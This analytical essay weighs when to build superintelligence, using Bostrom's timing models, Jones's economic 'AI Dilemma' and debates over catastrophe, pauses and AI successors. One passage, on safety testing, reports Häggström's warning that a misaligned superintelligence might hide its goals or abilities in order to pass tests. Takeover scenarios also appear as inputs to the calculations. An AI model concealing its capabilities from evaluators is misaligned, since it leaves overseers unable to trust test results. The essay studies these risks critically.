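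Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the result. That is true for the values of γ he tests, but they are fairly mild. A person with a γ of 0.26 refuses the coin flip for twice as much life and accepts it for a little over two and a half times as much. In the full version of the model, the break-even risk for building now or never is 72% without diminishing utility, 61% at a γ of 0.26 and only 23% at 0.8. The studies also concerned lives of ordinary length, and nobody has good evidence on how people value years of life beyond the first thousand.

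### A short pause once the system exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady pace. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, run it under tight restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

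In one scenario, AGI is available today and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 0.3 years for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when the risk starts falling more slowly, so the results largely repeat the durations Bostrom chose for illustration. The model is a good argument for pausing while progress is fast, but it doesn't establish whether that means three months or three years. A pause of 1.3 years also removes only about half the risk, so a starting risk of 50% would still be 26% at launch.

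If the chooser can also speed up the years before AGI, hurrying is often the better choice. Suppose AGI is ten years away and research in the meantime removes 5% of the risk a year. For a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to get to AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan works only if people who hurry to AGI get just as large a windfall and are able to pause once they get there. Bostrom doubts that anyone can do much about the first stage, which depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition.

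Changes in the ordinary death rate also affect the best length of pause. Systems just short of AGI might raise the death rate by helping people make biological weapons or start a major war. If AGI is available now and the starting risk is 20%, doubling the death rate cuts the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months. If medicine instead lowered the death rate to the level Bostrom expects after AGI succeeds, the best pause for a starting risk of 80% would rise from 6.3 to 18 years, or to almost 34 years with a 1.5% discount rate.

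Finally, Bostrom adds safety testing. The decision-maker does not know whether the risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and treats all seven as equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time. The best launch date then depends on the results, coming sooner after passes and later after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Testing never increases expected utility by more than 4%, partly because Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and rather insensitive.

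He also assumes that more dangerous systems fail his tests more often. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay critical of the paper, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its goals or abilities, and that current systems already show signs of the awareness needed to do this. Even a very dangerous system could pass a test it recognised, and each pass would wrongly persuade the chooser to launch sooner.

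### Who gains from an early launch

Individuals can differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes after success, so in the basic timing model that person initially loses nothing by waiting. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, they should want to wait more than twenty years. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch as soon as the risk is below 48%. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a launch and more to gain.

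Bostrom considers giving extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, as many policy analysts do. This usually favours an earlier launch, because the sick and the old have less time to wait for better odds, and poor people also tend to have fewer years left, even though poor countries have younger populations.

The result depends on who counts as worse off. If the worse off are the people with the fewest years left, the old get more weight and the launch should come sooner. Defining them as the people who have lived the fewest years gives more weight to the young and favours delay, but Bostrom thinks this is the wrong measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it.

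Bostrom also considers the view that extra years add little to a life after about seventy. Anyone who believes this should want a much later launch, because the long lives it could bring are worth less and the young might lose the ordinary lifespan that the old have already had. He replies that extra years look unattractive now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

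All these figures assume that everybody gets the new medicine, which some readers doubted. If only a tenth of people got 1,400 years and the rest stayed at 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. But the other nine-tenths would be taking that risk without benefiting, unless success improved their lives in some other way.

### How a pause can fail

Bostrom warns that the delays in his tables assume someone can choose a launch date, which nobody can. He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Development may move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require so much surveillance that it pushes governments towards totalitarianism.

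Another danger is that chips and algorithms keep improving while AI development is paused. When the pause ends, developers can make a sudden leap, and society has had no time to get used to the systems in between. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines (2026)* makes a similar point with a model of a single AI lab. An extra month of research protects everything the lab does later, but exposes people for another month to the systems it already has. In the simplest version, the lab later resumes the same path it would have followed without the pause, and a pause is worthwhile whenever the protection is greater than the exposure. Growth in computing power undermines this comparison, because a lab that has waited has more computing power when it restarts.

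Computing power can also limit how long rivals can sustain an agreement to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock (2026)* models a pause between a leader and a follower. In its main case, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than six after two years, even if everyone complies. The last review date the agreement can support is about 19 months in, or about 25 months if safety research keeps pace. These results depend on assumed rates of progress and risk, but if they are roughly right, rivals could manage the 1.3-year pause from Bostrom's phased model but not the nine-year wait from his simpler one.

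Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority to enforce it and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he puts that lead at only a few months, so the pause may be too short. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the military. An international ban with strict inspections would partly avoid that problem but would be more likely to become permanent.

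A pause could become permanent without anyone intending it, because on each planned launch date the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. His timing formula doesn't lead to endless postponement, because the launch threshold stays the same while the risk keeps falling towards it. One reader had thought it would, since each new generation could apply the formula afresh and postpone again.

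Another reader objected that much of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail. A real pause, the reader argued, would also halt progress in chips and algorithms, and would last until there was broad agreement that it was safe to continue. The reader added that governments already control nuclear material without a global dictatorship. This is a fair defence of a successful pause, but people can only decide to attempt one, and the attempt may fail. Suppose success would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, failure would raise it to 25%, and the two are equally likely. The attempt then lowers the expected risk to 17.5% and is worth making if the delay is short. If failure would instead raise the risk to 35%, the attempt increases the expected risk to 22.5%. Bostrom gives no probabilities for his fourteen failures, so his list is a reason to design a pause carefully but does not show that attempting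 one is a mistake.

### What living people care about

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that existing people want more than a long and pleasant life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also thought AI could help people understand the world, much of which is already a mystery to them. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

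That last wish is the hardest to set aside, because no opposite wish balances it. A person who counts only years of life is indifferent between a 20% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 20% of people, and hardly anyone thinks that way. Even a weak concern for future generations can matter. One reader reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, people maximize their own life expectancy, at 1,120 years, by waiting eight months. If they would settle for 1,008 years, they can wait 11 years, which lowers the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%.

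Others in the discussion doubted that people care much about the distant future. They pointed to falling birth rates, weak action on climate change and a survey in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Critics answered that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years. Bostrom is surely right that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people. But the reader's calculation holds as long as people would give up 112 years out of 1,120, even if they don't treat the two groups equally. None of the evidence on either side shows that they would refuse.

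### Medicine without superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares's point that medicine can advance without superintelligence also affects timing, since people who aged more slowly could live to see a later, safer launch. Bostrom accepts this. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, because that delay would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year delay does now.

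Critics complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a longevity breakthrough is, although he models the progress of safety research in detail. He replied that longevity research had been slow and that new treatments might be too expensive to reach most of the world. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he counts as another reason to pause late rather than early.

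Other readers asked about cryonics, the preservation of bodies or brains at low temperature. Bostrom sees at least a somewhat decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough for later revival. Someone who put the chance of revival after a successful launch at one half would see dying before the launch as about half as bad, and should accept a longer delay. They should also expect others to disagree, since, as Bostrom notes, hardly anybody signs up for cryonics.

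### One view among several

Few people hold only the person-affecting view. One critic on LessWrong argued that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk humanity's future for a small chance of immortality. The build-or-never model without discounting supports this, because a 3% chance of success is enough to justify the gamble. Any past generation offered those odds should have taken them, and we would very probably not exist.

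Bostrom defends the exercise as one part of a larger job. If ethics is complicated, he argues, it helps to work out what each view implies on its own, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view. The person-affecting view might then have a vote in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which several ethical views share influence over a decision. How much it would change the outcome depends on the voting rules. If people simply add up expected values, even a small weight on the impersonal view outweighs everything else, because on that view reducing risk by one percentage point is worth more than 10 million years of delay. If each view instead has influence in proportion to its credibility, the interests of people now alive could make the delay much shorter, though Bostrom has not worked out a compromise date.

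Many readers will come across the paper without these qualifications. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the abstract of Bostrom's paper in February 2026, and Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) described the paper in its subtitle as a "mathematical case for cautious acceleration". Kulveit had predicted that people would quote the careful version when challenged and the catchy one otherwise. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible, and added that he had no comparative advantage in staying "on message". His own wording sometimes makes the misreading easier, as when he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only for someone who counts only people alive today.

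Häggström, who ranks Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most on AI, is harsher. He accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability, because Bostrom can disown the reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation even though he chose to publish this calculation now and leave the impersonal one for later. Häggström has nightmares about policymakers taking the calculation literally. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life, and calls it paternalism to impose a far larger risk on them for their own good.

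Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too much, but he wants at least a solid majority to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom partly addresses this issue in his reply to Kulveit, where he says that a surgeon's patient makes the final decision but still benefits from an analysis of the odds, and that the analysis is useful whoever ends up deciding. This is a good defence of calculating the odds, but the analogy doesn't account for patients who disagree. The 20-year-old who should wait two decades and the 85-year-old who should go ahead today would have to undergo the same operation on the same day.

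## What the bad outcome is worth

Bostrom's model gives a failed launch a value of zero because it leaves everyone with no further years of life. Jones also sets the utility of death at zero. Using zero is not a problem in itself, but it matters how far catastrophe lies below the other outcomes. The table reuses the example in which not building is worth 40 and changes only the value of catastrophe.

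| Value of catastrophe | Break-even risk if success is worth 400 | Break-even risk if success is worth 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| −40 | 82% | 5% |
| −400 | 45% | 0.9% |
| −4,000 | 8% | 0.1% |

In the top row, catastrophe is as good as not building AI, so building it cannot make things worse. People who expect AI to build a worthwhile civilisation of its own should use a row near the top. People who think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths should use a lower row than those who count only the deaths. People who fear endless suffering may need the bottom row.

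### A chance that everyone dies, or certain death for some

If AI has a 10% chance of killing everybody, each person faces the same danger as if AI were certain to kill one person in ten, chosen at random. Jones's model adds up individual prospects, so it counts the two cases equally. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the cases should not count equally, and that this feeling could justify lower limits on risk.

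In footnote 21 of his paper, Bostrom suggests that the probability of doom could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A LessWrong reader objected with a hypothetical deal that would give 3% of people 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97% today. Under the model behind Bostrom's 97% figure, the deal is worth taking, because it leaves an average of 42 years per person (3% of 1,400), compared with 40 now. The reader expected nearly everyone else to find the deal reprehensible.

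The reader then argued that a launch with a 97% risk of extinction is even worse than this massacre. Both give each person the same chance of a long life, but the massacre leaves about 240 million survivors who can have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the massacre. Choosing the victims by lottery would make it fairer, and choosing whole groups of family and friends would spare the survivors some grief, but the massacre would still be horrible. The objection also applies at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic timing model is when the risk reaches 32%, and the equivalent massacre would kill about a third of humanity.

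Bostrom gave two reasons why the cases might differ. Killing people may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the results are equally bad. A lottery also gives people equal chances but very unequal lives, and some people care about equal outcomes. The first reason is more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene than to a company building the machine, since the company creates the risk. The second implies that extinction is in one respect better than the death of 97%, because everyone suffers the same fate. Few people would think this outweighs 240 million survivors.

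Some of the horror comes from the killing itself. If all 8 billion people freely chose an operation with a 5% risk of death, about 400 million would die, and nobody would call it a massacre. The example is therefore weak evidence that adding up individual risks is always wrong, but better evidence that consent matters and that counting expected deaths leaves out what happens to humanity afterwards.

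Economists use the term "catastrophe aversion" for the preference for avoiding one huge loss over smaller losses with the same expected total. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) traces the idea to work by Keeney in 1980. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies similar reasoning to a particle collider. If an experiment has a one-in-50-million chance of killing 6 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 120, and the paper argues that the risk is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. By the same reasoning, a 1% chance that AI kills everyone is at least as bad as 80 million certain deaths.

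It is doubtful that people have this preference. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) reviews studies of how people judge social risks and finds more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. It also explains that catastrophe aversion can conflict with fairness. Suppose two people are in danger. If one is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one person dies. If each has an independent even chance of dying, the risk is fairer, but a quarter of the time both die. A preference about ordinary disasters need not extend to extinction, though, because ordinary disasters leave survivors.

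Government spending shows no sign of a premium for avoiding extinction either. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones's later work on safety spending has to value the loss of everyone as the sum of individual losses. For comparison, she roughly estimates that the United States paid $3 billion to lower the chance that an asteroid would wipe out its population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may be bad at judging tiny probabilities. The second explanation seems likelier, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. In addition, about two-fifths of the risk in her estimate comes from smaller asteroids that would not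 threaten humanity.

The best reason for treating extinction differently is the loss of later generations. Jones leaves them out of the main calculation on safety spending but shows how to add them as a further loss on top of living people's remaining years. If that loss were as large as the 40 years, catastrophe would be valued at −40. The break-even risk would fall from 9% to 5% for someone who values success at 44, but only from 90% to 82% for someone who values it at 400. For the person who values success at 400 to have a break-even risk of 10%, the lost generations would have to count for 80 times as much as everyone now alive. A mild preference for humanity's survival therefore has little effect on whether to build if the expected gains are enormous.

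A takeover by AI might also leave some people alive. If it killed 90% of humanity and the survivors lived out their ordinary 40 years, the average across everyone, including the dead, would be 4 years. With success still worth 400 years, the break-even risk would rise only from 90% to 91%. If the survivors got 400 years each, the average would be 40, the same as not building, so building would have the higher expected value at any risk of takeover below 100%. Bostrom writes that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%. For that to be true, either hardly anyone dies in a takeover or the survivors live far longer than people do now. It is hard to see why a system that had killed 7 billion people would give the rest the medical care they would need to live for centuries.

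### If AI replaces humanity

Counting future generations makes extinction look worse, but minds might still exist after humans are gone. Barnett argues that the usual case for delaying AI overlooks this. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to settle the galaxy, whereas misaligned AI systems might kill or disempower humanity and then settle the galaxy themselves. A utilitarian who doesn't care which species has the wellbeing should then ask how good the AI civilisation would be.

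Barnett concludes that most people who argue for delay rely on a preference for the human species that does not come from utilitarianism. Barnett sees replacement by AI as similar to each generation dying and leaving the world to others, though terrible for the people alive when it happens. Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could still defend delay by arguing that the AI systems would lack consciousness or cause great suffering, but finds that effective altruists rarely argue for either claim in print.

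Here k is the value of the AI-run future as a fraction of the value of a good human one. On the impersonal view, with a billion good years ahead, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay if k is zero, 5 million if k is 0.5, and 1 million if k is 0.9. A ten-year delay that removed one percentage point of risk would do more harm than good on this view only if k were above 0.999999. The argument for delay therefore holds even if AI successors would have valuable lives, unless those lives would be almost exactly as valuable as those of human successors, or better.

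An AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than a human one, and Barnett recommends suspending judgement because there is so little evidence. Someone who does so has no value of k to put in the formula. If we instead assume the possibilities balance, k is one on average and the impersonal case for delay disappears. But a lean of one part in a thousand towards human futures would make the ten-year delay worthwhile again, and an equal lean towards AI would make it harmful to prevent a takeover.

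If the two futures are equally good, the decision depends on the interests of people alive now. Barnett supposes that a ten-year pause would cut everyone's risk of dying from AI from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during those ten years. Counting all those deaths against the pause assumes that AI medicine would otherwise arrive at once and save all of them. A critic accepted that, if future lives count for nothing, a pause has to remove roughly one percentage point of risk a year to be worth it, but expected it to remove notably more.

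### What the successors would feel and want

Whether the AI systems have experiences matters most to people who think only pleasure and suffering count. For them, a galaxy of unconscious machines is worth nothing. Barnett observes that many effective altruists are functionalists, who think consciousness depends on the computations a system performs and not on what it is made of. They have little reason to assume that AI will never be conscious.

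Barnett's own view gives weight to preferences. People who fear AI usually expect it to pursue its own goals, so if it had none, there would be less to fear as well as less to value. But having goals in this sense may not be enough to make the outcome valuable. The critic asked whether a thermostat, or a plant that grows towards the light, has preferences. Barnett answered that economic pressure will make many AI systems far more like people than either. That is a reasonable forecast about behaviour, but a system could behave like a person without anything being good or bad for it.

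Uncertainty about whether AI successors would be conscious does not by itself remove the impersonal case for delay. If they have an even chance of being conscious, and would be worth 80% as much as humans if they were, their expected value relative to humans, k, is 0.4. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 6 million years.

A separate problem is that a conscious AI civilisation might spend its time on things that people would find pointless. Critics say that humans care about much more than pleasure and that AI systems probably won't share those concerns, which would make the universe worse by human standards. Barnett asks whose standards these are, since living people disagree with one another and with their descendants, and says the argument sounds arbitrary if "human values" is replaced with "North American values". A good reply is that Barnett also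 makes a judgement about what matters when excluding rocks and plants for having no wellbeing or preferences. Barnett agrees that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view. The charge of favouring one species is therefore a problem for people who claim to be impartial utilitarians, but not for someone who openly prefers that humanity continue.

Barnett suspects that most people don't hold that preference very strongly. In one imagined future, everyone alive lives another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over. In the other, everyone alive has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans takes over. Most people would probably choose the first. But the first also gives living people 98 more years and a far better life, so the choice shows only that people care more about those benefits than about who comes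 next. A fairer test would give living people the same lives in both futures.

A commenter raised the same issue about the LessWrong calculation in favour of a pause, in which failure is worth almost nothing compared with success. The commenter valued a glorious future for humanity's descendants at 1,000 to 1,100, a dead universe at 0, and a universe run by "paperclippers", AI systems with goals that look pointless to people, at anywhere from 100 to 1,100. The table uses 1,050 for success and the original chances of success, 50% in 2034 and 70% in 2100. It leaves out the small loss from success coming later.

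| Value of an AI-run future | Building in 2034 | Building in 2100 | Chance of permanent collapse before 2100 that cancels the advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 525 | 735 | 29% |
| 100 | 575 | 765 | 25% |
| 600 | 825 | 915 | 10% |
| 1,100 | 1,075 | 1,065 | none needed |

Waiting has the higher value as long as the human future is better than the AI-run one. But the closer the two are in value, the smaller the danger from war or disease in the meantime has to be to make rushing the better choice. The calculation's author replied that the real disagreement was over how much the paperclip outcome is worth, and conceded that anyone who thinks it is good can use the formula to argue for rushing.

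### Futures worse than extinction

The commenter also gave a universe full of suffering a value of −10,000. If one failure in ten ended that way and the rest were worth 600, the average failure would be worth −460. Building in 2034 would then be worth 295 and building in 2100 would be worth 597, so a small chance of a terrible outcome restores a strong case for waiting. This assumes that only a failed launch could lead to such a universe, but people who kept control of AI might also create a terrible future.

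Optimists about the value of human survival appeal mainly to history. Violence, oppression, disease and poverty have declined, especially since the Enlightenment. People seem to want good outcomes more often than bad ones, and technology gives them more power to get what they want. People also gain from cooperating, as families, cities and trading nations do, and digital minds may too.

Pessimists answer that progress in wealth and technology also brought factory farming. If digital minds can suffer, people might create them in vast numbers and treat them as they now treat livestock. Such minds might have no political power and nothing to trade for better treatment. Someone could torture them to threaten a rival who cared about them. More wealth may not make people much happier either, since a long-running American survey found little change in happiness between 1972 and the pandemic.

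Either side can cite factory farming. Few people want animals to suffer, so the practice might end once there are cheaper ways to make meat. But people could end it now and choose not to. The past is also an uncertain guide if AI allows one group to make its values permanent, because later generations could not correct that group's mistakes.

An essay on an effective altruism forum scored more than a dozen such arguments and combined the scores in several ways. The expected value of human expansion into space came out highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how much the answer depends on how the guesses are combined, not how likely the future is to be bad, and the essay warns against trusting them much. Still, they are a fair challenge to anyone who assumes an enormous positive value.

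Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone made the same forecast. When people imagine the worst pains and the greatest pleasures, the pains tend to seem larger, so a future with equal amounts of both might be bad overall. A negative utilitarian, who thinks only suffering matters, cannot consider any future better than an empty universe.

Average utilitarians, who want the highest average wellbeing, can object even to a happy future if it would lower that average. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) compares future people with a "background population" whose lives nobody can now affect, such as everyone already dead. If the background population is very large, avoiding an existential catastrophe is good when future people would be better off on average than that population, and bad when they would be worse off.

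The possibility of a terrible future can count for or against building superintelligence, depending on what would cause that future. If it would come only from misaligned superintelligence, the value of catastrophe falls, and at −4,000 even someone who values success at 400 should refuse a risk above 8%. If people might use a well-controlled system to spread suffering, the value of success falls. A 10% chance that apparent success would turn out to be worth −2,000 lowers its average value from 400 to 160, and the break-even risk from 90% to 75%. If civilisation would become terrible without superintelligence, not building is worth less than 40, which strengthens the case for building.

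If the future could be worse than extinction, improving it can also matter more than lengthening it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction. If civilisation survives, there is a 90% chance of a good future worth 100 and a 10% chance of a bad one. The table compares halving the chance of extinction with halving the chance that survival turns out badly.

| Value of the bad future | Average value of survival | Gain from halving the chance of extinction | Gain from halving the chance of a bad future |
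|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 4 |
| −100 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| −1,000 | −10 | −1 | 44 |

In the last row, a delay would do harm if it only prevented extinction, but it could do a great deal of good if people used it to make a terrible future less likely. Pettigrew gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and reaches a similarly grim conclusion about preventing extinction. The table assumes that both improvements are equally easy to make, which many people doubt.

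### The Existential Choices debate

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated this choice in March 2025, during *Existential Choices Debate Week*. They voted on whether the next talented person or funder would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. The organisers defined "our" to include all intelligent life originating on Earth, so it would not count as extinction if AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation.

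William MacAskill, co-author of the case for strong longtermism, pointed out that this definition counts most AI safety work as improving the future. Someone who most wanted to stop superintelligence from killing humanity could therefore vote against prioritising extinction prevention. One participant explained in *Discussion Thread* that they had done roughly that, and a reader thought the vote was a mistake. Another participant ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly that preventing extinction should come first. An organiser then proposed counting an AI takeover as extinction only if the AI had no conscious or morally valuable minds. A critic noted that people who disagreed about the value of AI successors would then also disagree about what counts as extinction.

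Voters who favoured preventing extinction often doubted that anyone could improve the far future on purpose. One thought extinction might be the only event whose effects reliably last. Another said that a vision of the future that looked fine a century ago would probably look bad today, whereas survival is a good aim under most moral views. This is a good reason to be cautious about fixing values permanently, but a weaker objection to work that keeps options open. A third participant replied that if future people will find today's aims so objectionable, there may be less reason to ensure that they exist.

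On the other side, some voters thought that extinction already worries powerful people, while few are planning for a worthwhile future. Several cared mainly about preventing suffering. One person thought the far future was bad on average. When a reader asked why they didn't try to increase the risk of extinction, they answered that this would be hard to do without lying or killing people. Another participant pointed out that someone with this view could still persuade others to stop working on extinction risk. Even extinction might not end suffering, since wild animals could go on suffering for millions of years and aliens might later settle the same space.

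People can also favour improving the future without expecting it to be terrible. One post suggested that humanity might avoid extinction and still miss more than 99% of the future's potential value. If so, raising the future from 1% to 2% of its potential would double its expected value, as would raising the chance of survival from 50% to 100%.

One critic warned that publicly weighing extinction against other goals would alienate potential allies, and thought the debate had little practical use because few projects only reduce extinction risk or only improve the future if humans survive. Alignment research can do both. But some work, such as rules on how companies may treat digital minds, could prevent enormous suffering while hardly changing the chance that humans survive.

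## How fast gains lose their value, and what safety is worth

Economic models of AI usually measure its benefits as income, and extra income improves a person's life less the more they already have. Changing only how fast extra income loses value can move the break-even risk from under 3% to over 90%. Jones worked out this effect in the 2023 working paper and revised the model before publishing the paper in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

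### Why infinite income can be worth so little

Jones uses a utility function that is standard in macroeconomics. If c is what a person consumes in a year, the utility of that year is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

The parameter γ measures how strongly marginal utility diminishes. Bostrom applied it to years of life, whereas Jones applies it to income. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, which economists call log utility, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

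Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. When γ is above 1, the other term is negative, so without ū every life would count as worse than death. Jones chooses ū to fit what Americans pay to avoid small risks of dying. Those payments imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. If average consumption today counts as 1, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and one unit of utility is worth a year's consumption to an average person.

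| Consumption compared with today | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times | 8.3 | 6.9 | just under 6.5 |
| 55 times | 10 | 6.98 | just under 6.5 |
| Infinite | infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

If γ is above 1, c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. Even a year of unlimited consumption would be only a sixth better than a year today if γ is 2, and a twelfth better if γ is 3.

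Ord's *Robust Longterm Comparisons* shows that if AI would make every future year k times as good and change nothing else, the break-even risk is 1 − 1/k. At a γ of 2, even infinite income makes k only 7/6, so the break-even risk can't exceed about 14%. At a γ of 3, it can't exceed 8%.

### A machine that people can switch off

In Jones's simplest model, people choose how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year it runs, consumption grows by 10% and there is a 1% chance that everyone dies. Once they switch it off, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at the start.

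Running the AI for one more year puts every future year of life at a 1% risk. Since a year of life is worth six years' consumption, this costs 6% of a year's consumption for each of those years. The extra growth adds 10%, so people should switch the AI on. As they get richer, however, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, and the value of a year of life rises faster than consumption does. They should stop when

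u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. The left side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or ten.

With log utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. That takes 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. For comparison, American income per head has risen about 18-fold since 1870. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If γ is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, when the total risk is 2%.

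The one-in-three gamble raises utility from 6 to 10 if people survive, but they have only a 67% chance of surviving, so the expected utility is 6.7. Someone with log utility is therefore accepting a one-in-three chance that everyone dies for only a 12% gain in expected utility.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the risk from the first year of running the AI is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and the AI adds only 10%, so nobody should switch it on, whatever their γ. Running it is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%, and the best running time falls steeply as the risk approaches that level. With log utility, the best time is 40 years at a yearly risk of 1%, 20 years at 1.25% and two and a half years at 1.6%. Jones says both risks in the paper are made up, and no evidence about AI is precise enough to tell 1% a year from 2%.

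People with different incomes should also choose differently. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should refuse anything above about 0.8%. Interviewed for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones suggests that poor countries might be more willing than rich ones to accept the risk, and that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than most people. Their wealth should make these entrepreneurs more cautious, so if they still accept more risk, they must have a lower γ, a lower estimate of the risk or something to gain besides income.

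### One decision for good

In Jones's fuller model, people choose once between adopting AI permanently and never using it. Adopting it brings a single, immediate chance of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate. The table gives the break-even risk in each case.

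| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Every row comes from Jones's working paper except the one for γ = 1.5, which was calculated with Jones's formula. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. The break-even risk at that value is at least twice as high as at 2 if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but the difference is much smaller if it does.

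The figures in the first two columns are low because people would do well even without AI. In this model each future year counts 2% less than the one before, 1% because of discounting and 1% because people die. If γ is 2, utility can't exceed 7 a year, so the future can be worth at most 7/0.02, or 350. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, it is worth 325. Even infinite income would therefore add only 25, while extinction would take away 325, so the break-even risk is 25/350, or 7.1%. Growth of 10% a year would add about 17 of the 25.

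Log utility has no upper limit, so infinite income would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar result in a model of AI takeover. With realistic risk aversion, the model's representative person sometimes prefers that nobody develop transformative AI, and this preference reverses only if utility has no upper limit.

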